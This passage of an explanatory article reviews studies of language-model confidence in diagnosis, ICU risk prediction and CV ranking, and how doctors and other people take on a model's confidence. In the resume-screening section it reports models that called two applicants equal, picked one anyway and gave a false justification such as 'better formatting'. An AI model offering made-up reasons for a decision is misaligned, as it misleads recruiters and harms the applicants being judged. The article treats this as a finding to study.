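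That figure depends on strict marking, in which a list failed if it left out even one correct cause or included one wrong one. The models' overall accuracy was still between 81% and 90%, and in a regression, their accuracy on the lists was only 8 percentage points lower than on choosing tests, so many of the failed lists were probably close to correct.

Rao and colleagues conclude that models settle too early on a single answer. They did not ask the models for confidence levels, so the study can't show how sure the models were. But listing alternatives also expresses uncertainty. A doctor who reads only "pneumonia" has less reason to check for a blood clot in the lung than one who sees both diagnoses listed. A model can therefore leave a doctor too sure of a diagnosis without stating a confidence level. Reaching the correct diagnosis after the test results are in doesn't make up for omitting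 an alternative at the start.

### Explanations for patients

Patients can often read their own scan reports online and may ask a chatbot what they mean. In *Patient-Facing Radiology Communication with LLMs*, Shin, Park and colleagues (2026) simulated this with 200 reports from a Boston hospital and ten questions about each. Three models answered every question twice, once with the patient's age, sex, race and insurance and once without, and rated their confidence from 1 to 10. Another model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, graded the 12,000 answers. Radiologists checked a tenth of them, and their final grades matched Gemini's in 90.5% of cases.

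The models gave a confidence of at least 8 to 129 (88.4%) of the 146 most serious errors, which contained clinically significant misinformation. They were also this confident in nearly all their other answers. The error rates in the paper imply that each model gave at least 8 to about 97% or more of its answers. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's ratings gave some warning, since 10 of its 26 serious errors scored below 8. GPT-4o mini rated only 7 of its 113 serious errors below 8, and Grok 4 rated none of its 7 that low.

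These models are old by late 2026 standards. GPT-4o mini and Claude 3.5 Sonnet came out in 2024, and Grok 4 in July 2025. GPT-4o mini made more than three quarters of the serious errors, so the 88.4% mostly reflects the performance of one small model. Grok 4 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet gave fully accurate answers about 94% to 95% of the time.

Some errors came from judging patients by their group. One report on an 87-year-old described no relevant change, but a model given the patient's age described a rib fracture that the report did not confirm. Adding personal details raised the odds of an inadequate answer by 11% overall, though the data are also consistent with almost no effect.

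### A stroke complication predicted by a model and two specialists

In the two weeks after a weak spot in an artery bursts and bleeds around the brain, part of the brain may lose its blood supply. Doctors call this complication delayed cerebral ischaemia. *Phase-Based Dynamic Prediction of Delayed Cerebral Ischemia After Aneurysmal Subarachnoid Hemorrhage* (Ay, Tüfek Öztan and colleagues, 2026) compared GPT-5.5 Thinking with two intensive-care specialists at predicting it, using the records of 216 patients at a Turkish hospital. A separate panel determined that 60 patients had developed the complication and 141 had not, and could not decide about the other 15.

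The model and the specialists were given the same data, first from day 1 alone, then with day 3 and day 5 added. For each patient, they estimated the probability of the complication and assigned a risk category of low, moderate or high. A low-risk rating counted as false reassurance if the patient went on to develop the complication.

| Data available | AUC, model | AUC, specialists | False reassurance, model | False reassurance, specialists |
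|---|---|---|---|---|
| Day 1 | 0.703 | 0.724 and 0.712 | 7 of 60 | 9 and 14 of 60 |
| Days 1 and 3 | 0.709 | 0.728 and 0.725 | 3 of 60 | 7 and 12 of 60 |
| Days 1, 3 and 5 | 0.747 | 0.764 and 0.738 | 2 of 60 | 9 and 10 of 60 |

The model ranked patients by risk about as well as the specialists, each of whom had at least 14 years' experience in intensive care. This is a good result for a general chatbot, but the model gave exact percentages, which helps with ranking, while the specialists chose among four ranges of probability. When the researchers sorted the model's percentages into the same four ranges, its AUC on day 1 fell to 0.666, and they could no longer rule out that it was worse than the specialists by more than 0.10, the limit they had set in advance. A simple score for brain swelling on the first scan reached an AUC of 0.716, so the model had no clear advantage over a measure that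 doctors already have.

The model's probabilities were fairly well calibrated, though somewhat too high once it had the day 5 data. Their Brier scores were between 0.183 and 0.189. Giving every patient the base rate of 30% would have scored 0.210. By the formula used for the Fragile Families Challenge, the model's skill was therefore about 0.10 to 0.13, so most of the uncertainty about these patients remained.

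The model produced fewer false reassurances because it rated fewer patients low-risk. Among patients who stayed free of the complication, it rated only 30.5% low-risk, compared with about 53% for the specialists. The other 69.5% were false alarms, which could lead to extra scans and closer monitoring (doctors call this over-triage). Over all three rounds, the model gave 12 false reassurances and the specialists an average of about 30, but the model also raised about 95 more false alarms than a specialist did, or roughly five for each false reassurance it avoided.

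Calling fewer patients low-risk may make sense when a complication is serious and treatable, but may be a poor choice for a hospital with few intensive-care beds. The model gave fewer false reassurances because of where it drew the line between low and moderate risk, not because it was better at identifying the patients in danger. The specialists ranked patients about equally well, so they could probably have avoided a similar number of false reassurances by also calling fewer patients low-risk.

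Ay and colleagues also asked the model how confident it was in each risk estimate. Its stated confidence averaged 74% to 75% when the prediction was right and 73% when it was wrong, a difference too small for a doctor to use. The researchers conclude that the confidence was unreliable, and give as evidence that about a quarter of the predictions with at least 75% confidence were wrong. The near-identical averages are better evidence, because even a calibrated model is wrong a quarter of the time when it states 75%.

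The study covers one hospital and excludes patients who died before day 5, so it can't show how well the model would perform on the most severe cases.

### Too many predicted deaths

Other tests on real patients found much larger errors in the same direction. *Prompt-Sensitive Decision Behavior of Large Language Models* (Kuo, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested GPT-5.3 Instant on 435 intensive-care patients with bleeding inside the brain, 86 of whom died in hospital. Given 18 facts about each patient, the model ranked them well by risk of death, with an AUC of 0.86 to 0.87 depending on the prompt. XGBoost, trained on 1,016 other patients from the same hospitals, reached 0.91.

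The language model's predicted probabilities of death were far too high. With the simplest prompt, it gave a risk above 50% to 83 of the 86 patients who died, but also to about 154 of the 349 survivors. Only 35% of the patients with a predicted risk above 50% died, whereas at least half would have died if the predictions had been calibrated. XGBoost gave only about 17 survivors a risk above 50%, but it missed 36 of the deaths. Adding example patients to the prompt made the language model's estimates worse, raising the share of survivors with a predicted risk above 50% to 62%. All the examples were patients who had died, which probably made death look more common than it was.

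In *Understanding uncertainty in large language model predictions of early death*, Shah-Mohammadi, Millar and colleagues (2026) gave GPT-4o the notes from the first 24 hours of intensive care for patients with acute kidney failure. The model predicted death for 93% of those who died in hospital, but predicted survival for only 13% of those who survived. Its token probabilities often gave survivors almost no chance of surviving.

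An early-warning model caught 93% of deaths in a test, but doctors would have learned almost nothing from its warnings beyond the base rate. Researchers tested it on a sample in which about half the patients died, while in the full group of 4,714 admissions the figure was 19.3%. At the same error rates, the model would have flagged about 4,150 of those admissions, and about 20% of the flagged patients would have died.

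Part of this may be due to the prompt, which asked whether the patient was at high risk of dying. A patient can be at high risk and survive, so some of the answers marked wrong may have been reasonable. The notes also contributed, as the researchers found that those of misclassified survivors contained many alarming terms, such as sepsis and intubation, and only brief or qualified signs of recovery. Ren and colleagues' explanation for scores that are too high for everyone would also fit here, since a model can detect signs of severe illness without having an accurate estimate of how many such patients die.

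### Missed heart attacks

Models do not always err on the side of caution. In *ECG-based detection of occlusion myocardial infarction*, Akar, Kokulu and Sert (2026) tested whether models could recognise a blocked heart artery from an ECG, a recording of the heart's electrical activity. They used 36 recordings from real patients. Doctors had then examined the patients' arteries directly and found a blockage in 24 cases. Two chatbots judged each ECG five times, and the researchers took the majority answer. They did the same with the answers of five emergency specialists and five trainees.

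| Who read the ECGs | Blockages missed (of 24) | False alarms (of 12) |
|---|---|---|
| Queen of Hearts (trained for this task) | 1 | 4 |
| Emergency specialists | 8 | 1 |
| Emergency trainees | 9 | 6 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 10 | 6 |
| ChatGPT 5.2 | 11 | 1 |

For a patient with a blocked artery, a confident "no" can delay urgent treatment. Gemini's average confidence was 94% when it was right and 93% when it was wrong. ChatGPT's was lower but also hardly changed, at 75% when right and 73% when wrong. Gemini was right on only 20 of the 36 recordings, fewer than the 24 it would have got by answering "yes" every time. Its Brier score was 0.40, worse than the 0.25 it would have got by stating 50% every time.

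With so few recordings, the gap between ChatGPT and the specialists could be due to chance. The doctors also had to judge from the ECG alone, without the symptoms and history they would normally use. Queen of Hearts' result is more secure because it missed significantly fewer blockages than any of the others.

### Accurate answers and confidence in a particular case

Language models match or beat doctors in some tests. Managed Healthcare Executive describes a Pakistani trial that randomly assigned 58 physicians to work through six written cases with or without a model. Those with the model averaged 71.4% for diagnostic reasoning, compared with 42.6% for those without, and less experienced physicians benefited most. The model alone did better overall than the physicians who used it, but they beat it in about a third of cases. *Comparative Expert Evaluation of Multimodal Large Language Models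 for Pediatric Rash Diagnosis* cites a study of 61 childhood rashes in which ChatGPT and Gemini scored higher than the typical specialist, although their accuracy varied widely by disease.

A doctor who had to choose between these models and an average colleague might reasonably choose the model, but would also need to know which of its answers to check. Overall accuracy doesn't show this, because it is an average over many cases. Suppose model A is right about 90 of 100 patients and is 95% confident about each one. Model B is right about only 80, but its confidence varies. It is 96% confident about 50 patients and right about 48 of them, and 64% confident about the other 50 and right about 32 of them. A doctor with time to recheck 50 of model B's answers would recheck the less confident half, and correcting every error there would leave only 2 errors. Model A is equally confident about every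 patient, so the doctor would have to pick 50 at random, and correcting every error among them would leave about 5 of its 10 errors.

Grok 4 resembled model A in the radiology test. It was the most accurate of the three models, but it gave 69% of its answers the maximum confidence score of 10, including 114 that were inadequate.

The average also comes from the patients in the test, and the next patient may be unlike them. Maximin Lange, a researcher at King's College London, told Managed Healthcare Executive that models gave the same confidence scores to patients from settings the models weren't trained on as to textbook cases. This is one researcher's observation, not a measured rate, but doctors most need a warning when a patient is from such a setting.

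A hospital that tests a model's confidence directly may still get conflicting results from different measures. In *Diagnostic Accuracy of Multimodal Large Language Models*, a study of four diseases that cause blisters in the mouth, Claude had a better Brier score than Gemini (0.047 against 0.056) but a much worse expected calibration error, or ECE (0.251 against 0.083). The measures can disagree because the Brier score, unlike ECE, also depends on how well a model tells the diseases apart. A clinic might choose Claude if it wanted the most informative probabilities, but would do better with Gemini if it planned to use the stated percentages without adjusting them.

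## Ranking job applicants

A recruiter who asks a model to rank applicants often gets only an ordered list, without the percentages that a doctor could compare with patients' outcomes. Suppose a model scores three applicants 81, 80 and 45 out of 100. In the list, the one-point gap between the first two looks the same as the 35-point gap between the last two. The first applicant appears to be better than the second, even if the model barely distinguished between them.

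A ranking conveys confidence just as an unhedged answer does, and some prompts give the model no way to express doubt. *Monocultural Biases* (2026), which studies what happens when many employers rely on models with the same biases, includes a prompt that describes a vacancy and two applicants, a chief engineer and a senior project engineer. The prompt adds "Respond with applicant name only," so a model that rates the two equally still has to pick one.

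### Pairs with a known order

To check a ranking, researchers need to know which applicant was better. Castleman, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Validity in LLM-based Resume Screening*, had no data on applicants' later performance, so they created CVs whose correct ranking was known. They took 186 job descriptions from the recruitment platform Greenhouse and used language models to split each one into required and preferred qualifications. The models then wrote a basic CV with exactly the required qualifications. Removing one to three of these produced a weaker applicant, and adding one to three preferred qualifications produced a stronger applicant. The researchers checked 80 pairs by hand and removed four with minor errors.

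Nine models then compared the CVs in pairs and could decline to choose. The table shows seven of the models. The lower figure in each range is for CVs written by Claude Sonnet 4 and the higher one is for CVs written by Gemini 2.5 Pro. The last column covers pairs of equally qualified software engineers, where declining to choose was the right response.

| Model | Chose the better applicant, one qualification apart | Chose the better applicant, three apart | Declined to choose between equals |
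|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 87–93% | 99% | 95% |
| GPT-5 | 83–90% | 98–99% | 98% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 82–88% | 98% | 99% |
| DeepSeek 3.1 | 66–73% | 91–95% | 90% |
| GPT-4o mini | 50–59% | 86–97% | 72% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 64–67% | 73–81% | 18% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 44–50% | 76–88% | 96% |

The best models nearly always recognised a difference of three qualifications between applicants, but missed a difference of one in roughly 10% to 15% of pairs. Castleman and colleagues suspect that small differences are common among applicants for competitive jobs, where a ranking matters most.

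Most failures were abstentions, and for the typical model only 7% were choices of the weaker applicant. This makes the share of correct choices a misleading way to compare models. On software engineering jobs, Llama 3.3 70B chose the better applicant in 72% of pairs and Llama 3.1 8B in 74%. But the larger model declined to choose in 26% of pairs and chose the weaker applicant in only about 2%, while the smaller one declined in 12% and chose the weaker applicant in about 14%. A recruiter who reviews the undecided pairs would be much safer with the larger model, but software that needs a complete ranking would have to find some way to order them.

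The models did worse on CVs adapted from real ones that people had posted on Reddit. For software engineers, the share of correct choices fell by an average of 9 percentage points, mostly because the models declined to choose more often.

### Failing to recognise a tie

For the equal pairs, the researchers copied a CV, reworded it without changing the qualifications, and gave the two versions names or awards that suggested a different race or gender. A model that always declined to choose would get a perfect score on these pairs, so the score is informative only alongside the results for the unequal pairs. GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4 did well on both kinds of pairs for software engineers. Llama 3.1 8B picked a winner in 82% of the equal pairs.

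How often models declared a tie also depended on the job and the prompt. GPT-5 declared a tie in 98% of equal pairs of software engineers but 84% of equal pairs of nurse practitioners. When another language model rephrased the instructions without changing their meaning, Claude Sonnet 4's rate for software engineers fell from 95% to 72%. When a person rephrased them, the rate for Gemma 3 12B, a small Google model, rose from 37% to 89%. An employer who rewords a prompt could therefore unintentionally make a model choose between equal applicants much more often, and would not be able to tell from the rankings.

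The models' explanations could also hide a tie. Some described the applicants as equally qualified but then included a false reason for the choice, such as "better formatting" when the formatting was similar. A recruiter who read only the explanation would think the model had found a real difference.

### Group differences in both directions

If a model cannot separate two applicants by their qualifications, it may choose between them based on a sign of race or gender. When an award or membership signalled an applicant's race and gender, the models chose White men over equally qualified rivals 14% of the time, compared with 22% for White women, 24% for Black men and 25% for Black women. When names were the only signal, the rates were all between 10% and 12%.

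Castleman and colleagues suggest that training against bias may have over-corrected the models. The awards could also explain part of the gap. One example in the paper is an award from a "National Association of" professionals of a particular demographic group. If the White men's version followed the same template, it would have been unusual among the ordinary CVs a model is trained on. That might explain why the gap nearly vanished when only names differed.

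The group that the models favored also varied. When the models had to choose, they generally selected White men least often, though GPT-5 showed almost no difference between groups. For a German-speaking sales job, the gaps were smaller or reversed. When the models could decline to choose, they selected White software engineers more often than Black ones. In equal pairs of wind turbine technicians, GPT-4o mini preferred the woman 49% of the time and the man 33%, while Claude Sonnet 4 preferred the man 7% of the time and the woman 4%.

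Studies have found different patterns of bias linked to applicants' names. *Can AI Judge You?* (Roy, Majumdar and Deb, 2026) cites a large experiment by An and colleagues (2025) in which models scored applicants with female names higher and those with Black male names lower. Its own test of four large open models found little or no bias linked to names, including Indian surnames associated with caste. An employer therefore has little assurance that a result for one model and one job will hold for another.

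### The same evidence in a different layout

The wording and layout of a CV can also change an applicant's rank. In *Competence-Preserving Resume Perturbations Expose Presentation Sensitivity in LLM Screening*, Chen and Xiao (2026) used a US database of occupations to invent 102 applicants, six for each of 17 kinds of job. Two of each six were qualified, two borderline and two underqualified. Each applicant had a CV in bullet points and four altered versions: a wordier one, one in paragraphs, one in the polished prose of an AI writing tool, and one with the jumbled text that can result when software extracts words from a file. An automatic check removed versions that had lost or gained relevant facts.

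The models scored each CV separately, and the researchers compared the scores afterwards, so the order in which a model saw two applicants could not affect the result. They used two measures:

validity = share of unequal pairs in which the stronger applicant gets the higher score

flip rate = share of altered versions in which the result differs from that of the original CVs.

Suppose Ana is qualified for a job and Ben is borderline, and a model scores both from 1 to 10.

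| Version of both CVs | Ana | Ben | Ranked first | Correct | Differs from the original |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bullet points (original) | 8 | 7 | Ana | Yes | – |
| Wordier | 8 | 6 | Ana | Yes | No |
| Paragraphs | 7 | 8 | Ben | No | Yes |
| AI-polished | 9 | 8 | Ana | Yes | No |
| Jumbled layout | 6 | 6 | Tie | No | Yes |

Ana comes first in three of the five versions, so validity is 0.6. The result changes in two of the four altered versions, so the flip rate is 50%. A model can do well on one measure and badly on the other. A model that always put Ben first would have a flip rate of zero and a validity of zero. A model that put Ben first in the original and Ana first in all four altered versions would have a flip rate of 100% and a validity of 0.8.

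Llama 3.1 8B had the highest validity of the language models, 0.781, but its results changed in 29.6% of comparisons (its flip rate). Mistral 7B had a validity of 0.644 and a flip rate of 41.4%. Flip rates for all six models ranged from about 28% to 46%, using the prompt format with the better validity for each model. Simple keyword matching had a flip rate of only 4% to 5%, mainly because the altered CVs kept many of the same phrases, and its validity was below 0.5.

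These flip rates overstate how often a worse applicant overtook a better one. A change from a win to a tie counts as a flip, and about a fifth of the pairs compared applicants at the same level, so neither order was correct. If two equal applicants were competing for the last interview, though, a flip would still decide who got it. The test may understate the problem in one respect, because it changed both applicants' CVs in the same way. In a real pool, one applicant may use a polished template while another's file comes out jumbled.

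All six models were small open ones that can run on a single graphics processor, so a leading commercial model may have different flip rates.

### Newer and commercial models

The closest test of recent commercial models varied the cover letter instead of the CV. In *AI evaluators favor job applications written by certain AI models*, Pagan, Ebling and colleagues (2026) used ten real job advertisements, each with 50 real CVs, and had 11 models write a letter for every applicant. Nine models, including Gemini 3.5 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4.6, then scored the applications from 1 to 10.

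These models gave consistent scores and largely ranked applicants similarly. When they were given the CV, changing which model wrote the letter moved the average score by only about a tenth of a point, but small changes mattered near the cutoff. Pagan and colleagues split the 50 applicants into a top 25 and a bottom 25 by CV score, then added the letters. When the same model wrote every letter, about two of the top 25 still lost their places, which the researchers attribute to noise in the scoring. Nearly two more lost their places in the worst combination, where the stronger applicants used a small free model and the weaker ones used DeepSeek V3.2.

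An employer who interviewed the top 25 would not see that the applicants in 25th and 26th place were almost interchangeable. The CVs and jobs were real, but the researchers paired them and did not ask human recruiters whether the top 25 were the better applicants.

Models can also favour their own writing. *AI Self-preferencing in Algorithmic Hiring* (2025) reports that three models consistently preferred CV summaries they had written themselves to human-written ones, even when human judges thought the human version was better. This resembles the extra confidence models have in their own answers.

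The form of the question also affects how a model ranks applicants. In the test by Roy and colleagues, which used 210 CVs and 14 jobs, the order in which a model saw two applicants significantly affected which one it chose. Numerical scores generally distinguished levels of qualification better than pass-or-fail verdicts. Recruiters could detect the order effect by asking about each pair twice, with the order reversed the second time, and could treat any disagreement as a tie.

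### A better CV and better work

All these tests define the better applicant by what is on paper, which can be only weakly linked to how well someone would do the job. Van Iddekinge, Arnold and colleagues (2019) combined earlier studies in *A meta-analysis of the criterion-related validity of prehire work experience* and concluded that the measures of experience employers use for screening are generally poor predictors of performance and staff turnover. Across 44 samples with 11,785 people, the correlation between experience before hiring and performance in the job was only 0.06.

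If experience and performance both follow a bell curve, a correlation of r means that the more experienced of two randomly chosen employees performs better with probability

1/2 + arcsin(r)/π.

If the correlation between experience and job performance is 0.06, the more experienced of two applicants will perform better about 52% of the time. A model that always ranked the more experienced applicant first could therefore get a perfect score on CVs that differed only in experience, yet predict performance little better than chance. Other qualifications may predict performance better, but scoring a model against a constructed order cannot show which ones do.

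In *Decision Traces*, Shafiq (2026) compared keywords in the profiles of 10,765 insurance agents at one company with their later sales. After a strict correction for the number of tests, none of the 3,597 keywords predicted that an agent would reach a sales target. Agents with insurance experience reached it less often than those without (28.0% against 33.7%). Shafiq's company sells a competing screening tool, and the data cover only people who were hired. If managers hired inexperienced applicants only when those applicants had other strengths, experience could look harmful among employees even if it helped applicants in general.

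Agreement with recruiters cannot replace such data. *Human and LLM-Based Resume Matching* (2025) found only a weak correlation between the ratings that humans and GPT-4, an older model, gave to 736 real CVs, but the correlation does not show whose ratings were better. Zhao and Wei (2026), in *From Matching Models to Recruiting Agents*, point out that recruiters disagree with one another and may repeat past injustices.

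A proper test would have a model score applicants using only what the employer knew at the time, and would hide the scores from the people deciding whom to hire. The employer would then record how well the people it hired performed and how long they stayed, allowing for those who had started too recently to judge. It would also need to hire some applicants whom the model ranked low, because nobody can observe how rejected applicants would have done. With enough pairs of employees, researchers could calculate how often the higher-ranked one did better for a given gap in scores, and use that as the probability missing from the ranking.

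Alidaee, Khanna and Koning (2026), in *Learning about Markets from Models*, studied 8,119 workers at three large employers in Mexico. The workers answered 42 questions about traits such as diligence and emotional control before their employers began using the answers for screening, and the employers recorded who stayed longer than 90 days. An algorithm was trained on one employer's workers and then compared pairs of workers, one who stayed and one who left. It ranked the one who stayed higher at least 85% of the time at that employer, but did no better than chance at the other two. Traits that raised the predicted chance of staying at one employer lowered it at another. These were conventional algorithms using questionnaires, not language models reading CVs, but the result suggests that a general ranking of applicants may miss what matters to a particular employer.

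Field experiments with language models have so far tested interviews, not CV rankings. *Quantifying the Benefits of AI-Assisted Recruitment* (Aka, Palikot and colleagues, 2025) describes an experiment in which some recruiters, chosen at random, received a report from an AI-led interview in addition to the CV. Of the applicants these recruiters shortlisted, 46% passed a final interview with a manager who did not know which group they came from, compared with 29% of those shortlisted without the report. The difference was only just statistically significant, and two of the researchers work for the platform that conducts the interviews. The report probably helped by adding new information, since in a second experiment about a fifth of the applicants who completed the AI interview could not demonstrate a required skill they had listed. The study had no data on performance or retention after hiring.

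*Voice AI in Firms* (Jabarian and Henkel, 2026) reports an experiment that followed applicants into the job. Applicants interviewed by an AI were 12% more likely to receive an offer, and more of them started work and stayed, with no loss of productivity among those hired. But human recruiters evaluated the interviews and made the hiring decisions for the 70,000 applicants (Jabarian, 2025), so the experiment did not test a model's ranking.

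## How people adopt a model's confidence

In most of the uses described so far, a person reads the model's output before anyone acts on it. A doctor can order another test, and a recruiter can ignore a ranking. Their review protects patients and applicants only if they notice which answers are wrong. A model's overall accuracy doesn't show this, and the model may give all its answers in the same assured tone.

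Even a model's internal confidence would only partly solve this. According to *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward* (2026), this confidence typically separates right from wrong answers to factual questions with an AUC of 0.70 to 0.85. In one of the paper's examples, cutting a model's error rate from 25% to 5% would require discarding more than half of the model's right answers.

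Readers usually have less information, because they see only the text. They may accept a machine's output without checking it enough, a tendency psychologists call automation bias and studied in aviation, medicine and the armed forces long before chatbots. *When Helpfulness Overrides Causal Caution* (2026) argues that language models add to the problem because their fluent explanations make advice seem more credible.

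### What readers infer from an explanation

Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024), in *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, measured how well people can judge a model's answers from the text alone. They recruited 301 people in the United States, who each read 40 answers from GPT-3.5, Google's PaLM 2 or a version of GPT-4o and estimated the chance that each answer was right. The researchers compared these estimates with the models' token probabilities, which the participants could not see. They defined two gaps, which amount to

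calibration gap = readers' expected calibration error − model's expected calibration error

discrimination gap = model's AUC − readers' AUC.

The first gap measures how much worse readers are than the model at judging how often it is right, and the second measures how much worse they are at telling its right answers from its wrong ones.

Participants who read the models' ordinary explanations generally thought the models were more accurate than they were. Their estimates of whether each answer was correct had AUCs of 0.59 to 0.60, only a little better than guessing, while the models' token probabilities had AUCs of 0.75 to 0.78. Participants who considered themselves knowledgeable about a topic were no better at judging the answers.

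Some of the calibration gap may come from the choice of questions. The researchers picked them to cover the whole range of token probabilities, so the models were right only 50% to 63% of the time. Readers who expected the usual accuracy would have overestimated how often the models were right. This explains less of the discrimination gap, because readers who were too confident in every answer could still have rated the right ones above the wrong ones.

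In a second experiment, the researchers varied the wording and length of the explanations. Readers were less confident in answers that began "I am somewhat sure" than in those that began "I am sure", and least confident in those that began "I am not sure". Longer explanations raised readers' confidence but did not help them spot errors. The average AUC was 0.54 for long explanations and 0.57 for answers that gave only a statement of certainty. A recruiter might trust four paragraphs about an applicant more than one sentence, even if both are based on the same CV.

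Steyvers and colleagues then simulated a model whose wording matched its token probabilities by keeping only the estimates from cases where the two agreed. Both gaps narrowed, but the participants' own answers to the multiple-choice questions became no more accurate. Across these experiments, participants gave the same answer as the model 82% of the time. When they chose a different answer, they were right 33% of the time and the model was right 39% of the time, so a warning that an answer is doubtful is of limited use to someone who has no other way to find the right one.

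### Physicians given planted errors

Doctors should be better able to catch a model's mistakes because they have knowledge of their own. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* describes a randomised trial that tested whether they do, held in Pakistan between June and August 2025. The 44 participating physicians had all completed 20 hours of training in using language models and evaluating their output. Each had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult GPT-4o's recommendations and ordinary reference sources. Half received the recommendations unchanged, while the other half received a set in which the researchers had put deliberate errors into three of the six.

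Three physicians scored each answer's list of possible diagnoses, the evidence for and against each one, and the proposed next steps. They did not know which group the participant belonged to.

| Outcome | Unchanged advice | Errors in three cases | Adjusted difference (95% confidence interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnostic reasoning score | 84.9% | 73.3% | −14.0 points (−19.7 to −8.3) |
| First-choice diagnosis correct | 90.5% | 76.1% | −18.3 points (−26.6 to −10.0) |

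These averages include the three cases without errors. If the two groups of physicians did equally well on those, the errors lowered reasoning scores on the other three by about 28 points. Consulting the model was optional, and NEJM Clinician reports that about 70% of participants in both groups did so.

Physicians in the trial did much worse with flawed advice than with good advice. The trial cannot show how much of the difference came from being misled, because physicians given flawed advice also missed the good advice that the others received on the same three cases, and no group worked without a model. The good advice may have helped a lot, since physicians who worked without a model in another Pakistani trial averaged only 42.6%, although the cases may have differed in difficulty.

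Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2026) tested a warning signal in a second randomised trial, *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*. In the trial, 72 physicians with AI training assessed six cases with optional recommendations from ChatGPT-5.1. For every physician, the recommendations in three cases contained serious planted errors. One group also saw the model's accuracy on a benchmark, along with a rating and a green, amber or red traffic-light signal for each recommendation. The rating averaged accuracy scores from three language models of different families.

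The physicians who saw the warnings scored 7.6 percentage points higher (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9), so the true benefit could be small or substantial. The trial tested the benchmark figure and the traffic light together, so it is unclear which one helped. Only the traffic light could point to particular errors, because the benchmark figure was the same for every case. The traffic light may work less well outside a trial, because other models can probably detect an error that a researcher has planted more easily than a mistake they would make themselves.

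### Fewer people say "I don't know"

People who are unsure about a patient or applicant can wait for more information before judging, but access to a model may make them less willing to do so. *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro, 2026) reports five experiments with 3,132 participants. Each participant got six questions about small visual details in films, such as the colour of a turtle in an animated film, and could decline to answer any of them. Some had access to answers from Step 3.5 Flash, a model the researchers chose because it nearly always got these questions wrong.

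In the last three experiments, some participants earned 10 cents for each right answer and lost 10 cents for each wrong one. Declining cost nothing. The advice was available on request, except in experiment 4, where it appeared automatically.

| Experiment | Declined, no AI | Declined, with AI | Correct, no AI | Correct, with AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1a | 36% | 6% | – | – |
| 1b | 44% | 3% | – | – |
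| 2, unpaid | 17% | 1% | 28% | 10% |
| 2, paid for accuracy | 21% | 2% | 33% | 17% |
| 3, unpaid | 32% | 2% | 28% | 11% |
| 3, paid for accuracy | 41% | 8% | 27% | 16% |
| 4, unpaid | 35% | 1% | 27% | 7% |
| 4, paid for accuracy | 39% | 7% | 27% | 14% |

Participants with access to the AI almost never declined to answer. They also gave fewer right answers than those without it, so some must have missed questions they would otherwise have got right, but they were far more confident. In the second experiment, average confidence without payment was 30 out of 100 for people without AI and 76 for people with it.

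Paying participants for accuracy helped somewhat. Those who could choose whether to ask for advice did so less often (in experiment 3, on 4.5 of the six questions instead of 5.3), and those with access to AI gave more right answers. But participants with AI still declined to answer far less often than those without it. The figures for experiment 3 imply that a paid participant lost about 36 cents over six questions with AI and about 3 cents without it, while declining every question would have cost nothing.

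Marcoccia and colleagues argue that this cannot be sensible delegation, because the advice was usually wrong. But the participants did not know that. They may have learned from experience that chatbots usually answer film questions correctly, and several leading models did get most of these questions right when the researchers tested those models. Trusting the advice could have been reasonable at first. The results show that most people could not tell from the answers that this model was guessing. Nobody has tested whether people stop saying "I don't know" to the same extent when the advice is usually right.

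### Confidence that remains after the AI has gone

People can also adopt an AI's level of confidence. In *As Confidence Aligns*, Li, Yang and colleagues (2025) asked 270 people to predict whether strangers earned more than $50,000 a year, based on eight facts such as age, occupation and education. Participants made 40 predictions alone, then 40 with an AI, then another 40 alone, and rated their confidence each time. The AI was a conventional algorithm that displayed its confidence as a percentage. In the middle round, its predictions were correct for 80% of the people, and its average confidence was 80.4%.

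The participants' average confidence moved closer to the AI's in the middle round, even though they rated each of their own predictions before seeing the AI's. Confidence fell among some people who had been more confident than the AI and rose among some who had been less confident. When the AI acted as an adviser, people's confidence differed from the AI's average by an average of 7.9 points for their first answers and 3.0 points for their final decisions. The shift lasted into the final round when people got no feedback on which predictions were right, but with feedback, their confidence in that round was no longer clearly different from where it had started.

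This AI was well calibrated, but its confidence was too high for the people who adopted it. On their own they were right only 64% of the time, and their accuracy did not improve. In the middle round, 201 of the 270 people were overconfident but still less confident than the AI, so moving closer to its 80% confidence made their calibration worse. People's confidence was weakly correlated with their accuracy in the first round (0.17), but this correlation had disappeared by the last.

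All participants worked with the AI in the middle round, so practice might explain some of the change. The effect of feedback is better evidence because the researchers assigned feedback at random. A language model that expresses confidence in words might have a different effect.

People can do better on a task with AI and still misjudge how well they did. *Beyond the Steeper Curve* (Koch, 2026) describes experiments by Fernandes and colleagues in which people used a language model to solve logic problems from a law school entrance exam. They scored about 3 points higher than people normally do without one, but overestimated their scores by about 4 points.

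### When a model sometimes abstains

If a model declined to answer when it was unsure, readers would see fewer bad answers, but they might also draw conclusions about the answers it still gave. Wolczynski, Liel and colleagues (2026) tested this in *The Differential Effects of AI Abstention on Advice Acceptance* with 455 people who made eight decisions about matters such as retirement savings and credit cards. One group received AI advice on every decision. The other group was told that the AI would advise only when its input was likely to help, and it gave them no advice on two of the decisions. Both groups received advice on the last two decisions, where the researchers measured how often people switched to the recommended option.

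| Participants | AI always advised | AI sometimes abstained |
|---|---|---|
| Saw themselves as financially expert (top 30%) | 38.2% switched | 53.3% switched |
| Everyone else | 73.4% switched | 68.1% switched |

Abstention made self-described experts more willing to take later advice. Other participants became slightly less willing, but the change was not statistically significant. Wolczynski and colleagues suggest that experts find it tiring to keep comparing advice with their own judgment, and that a few abstentions give them some relief. Another possible reason is that the group with constant advice was twice advised to switch to a particular option even if their own choice was equally good, which may have made confident people less receptive to advice.

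The AI in this experiment abstained at random and its advice was always sound, so people did no harm by accepting more of it. With a real model, some of the answers it did give would be confident errors. A doctor who has seen a model decline difficult cases might take its next answer as a sign that the case is easy, and check the answer less carefully. The experiment did not test this, but it showed that abstaining on one case can change how people treat advice on another.

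### Recruiters who check less

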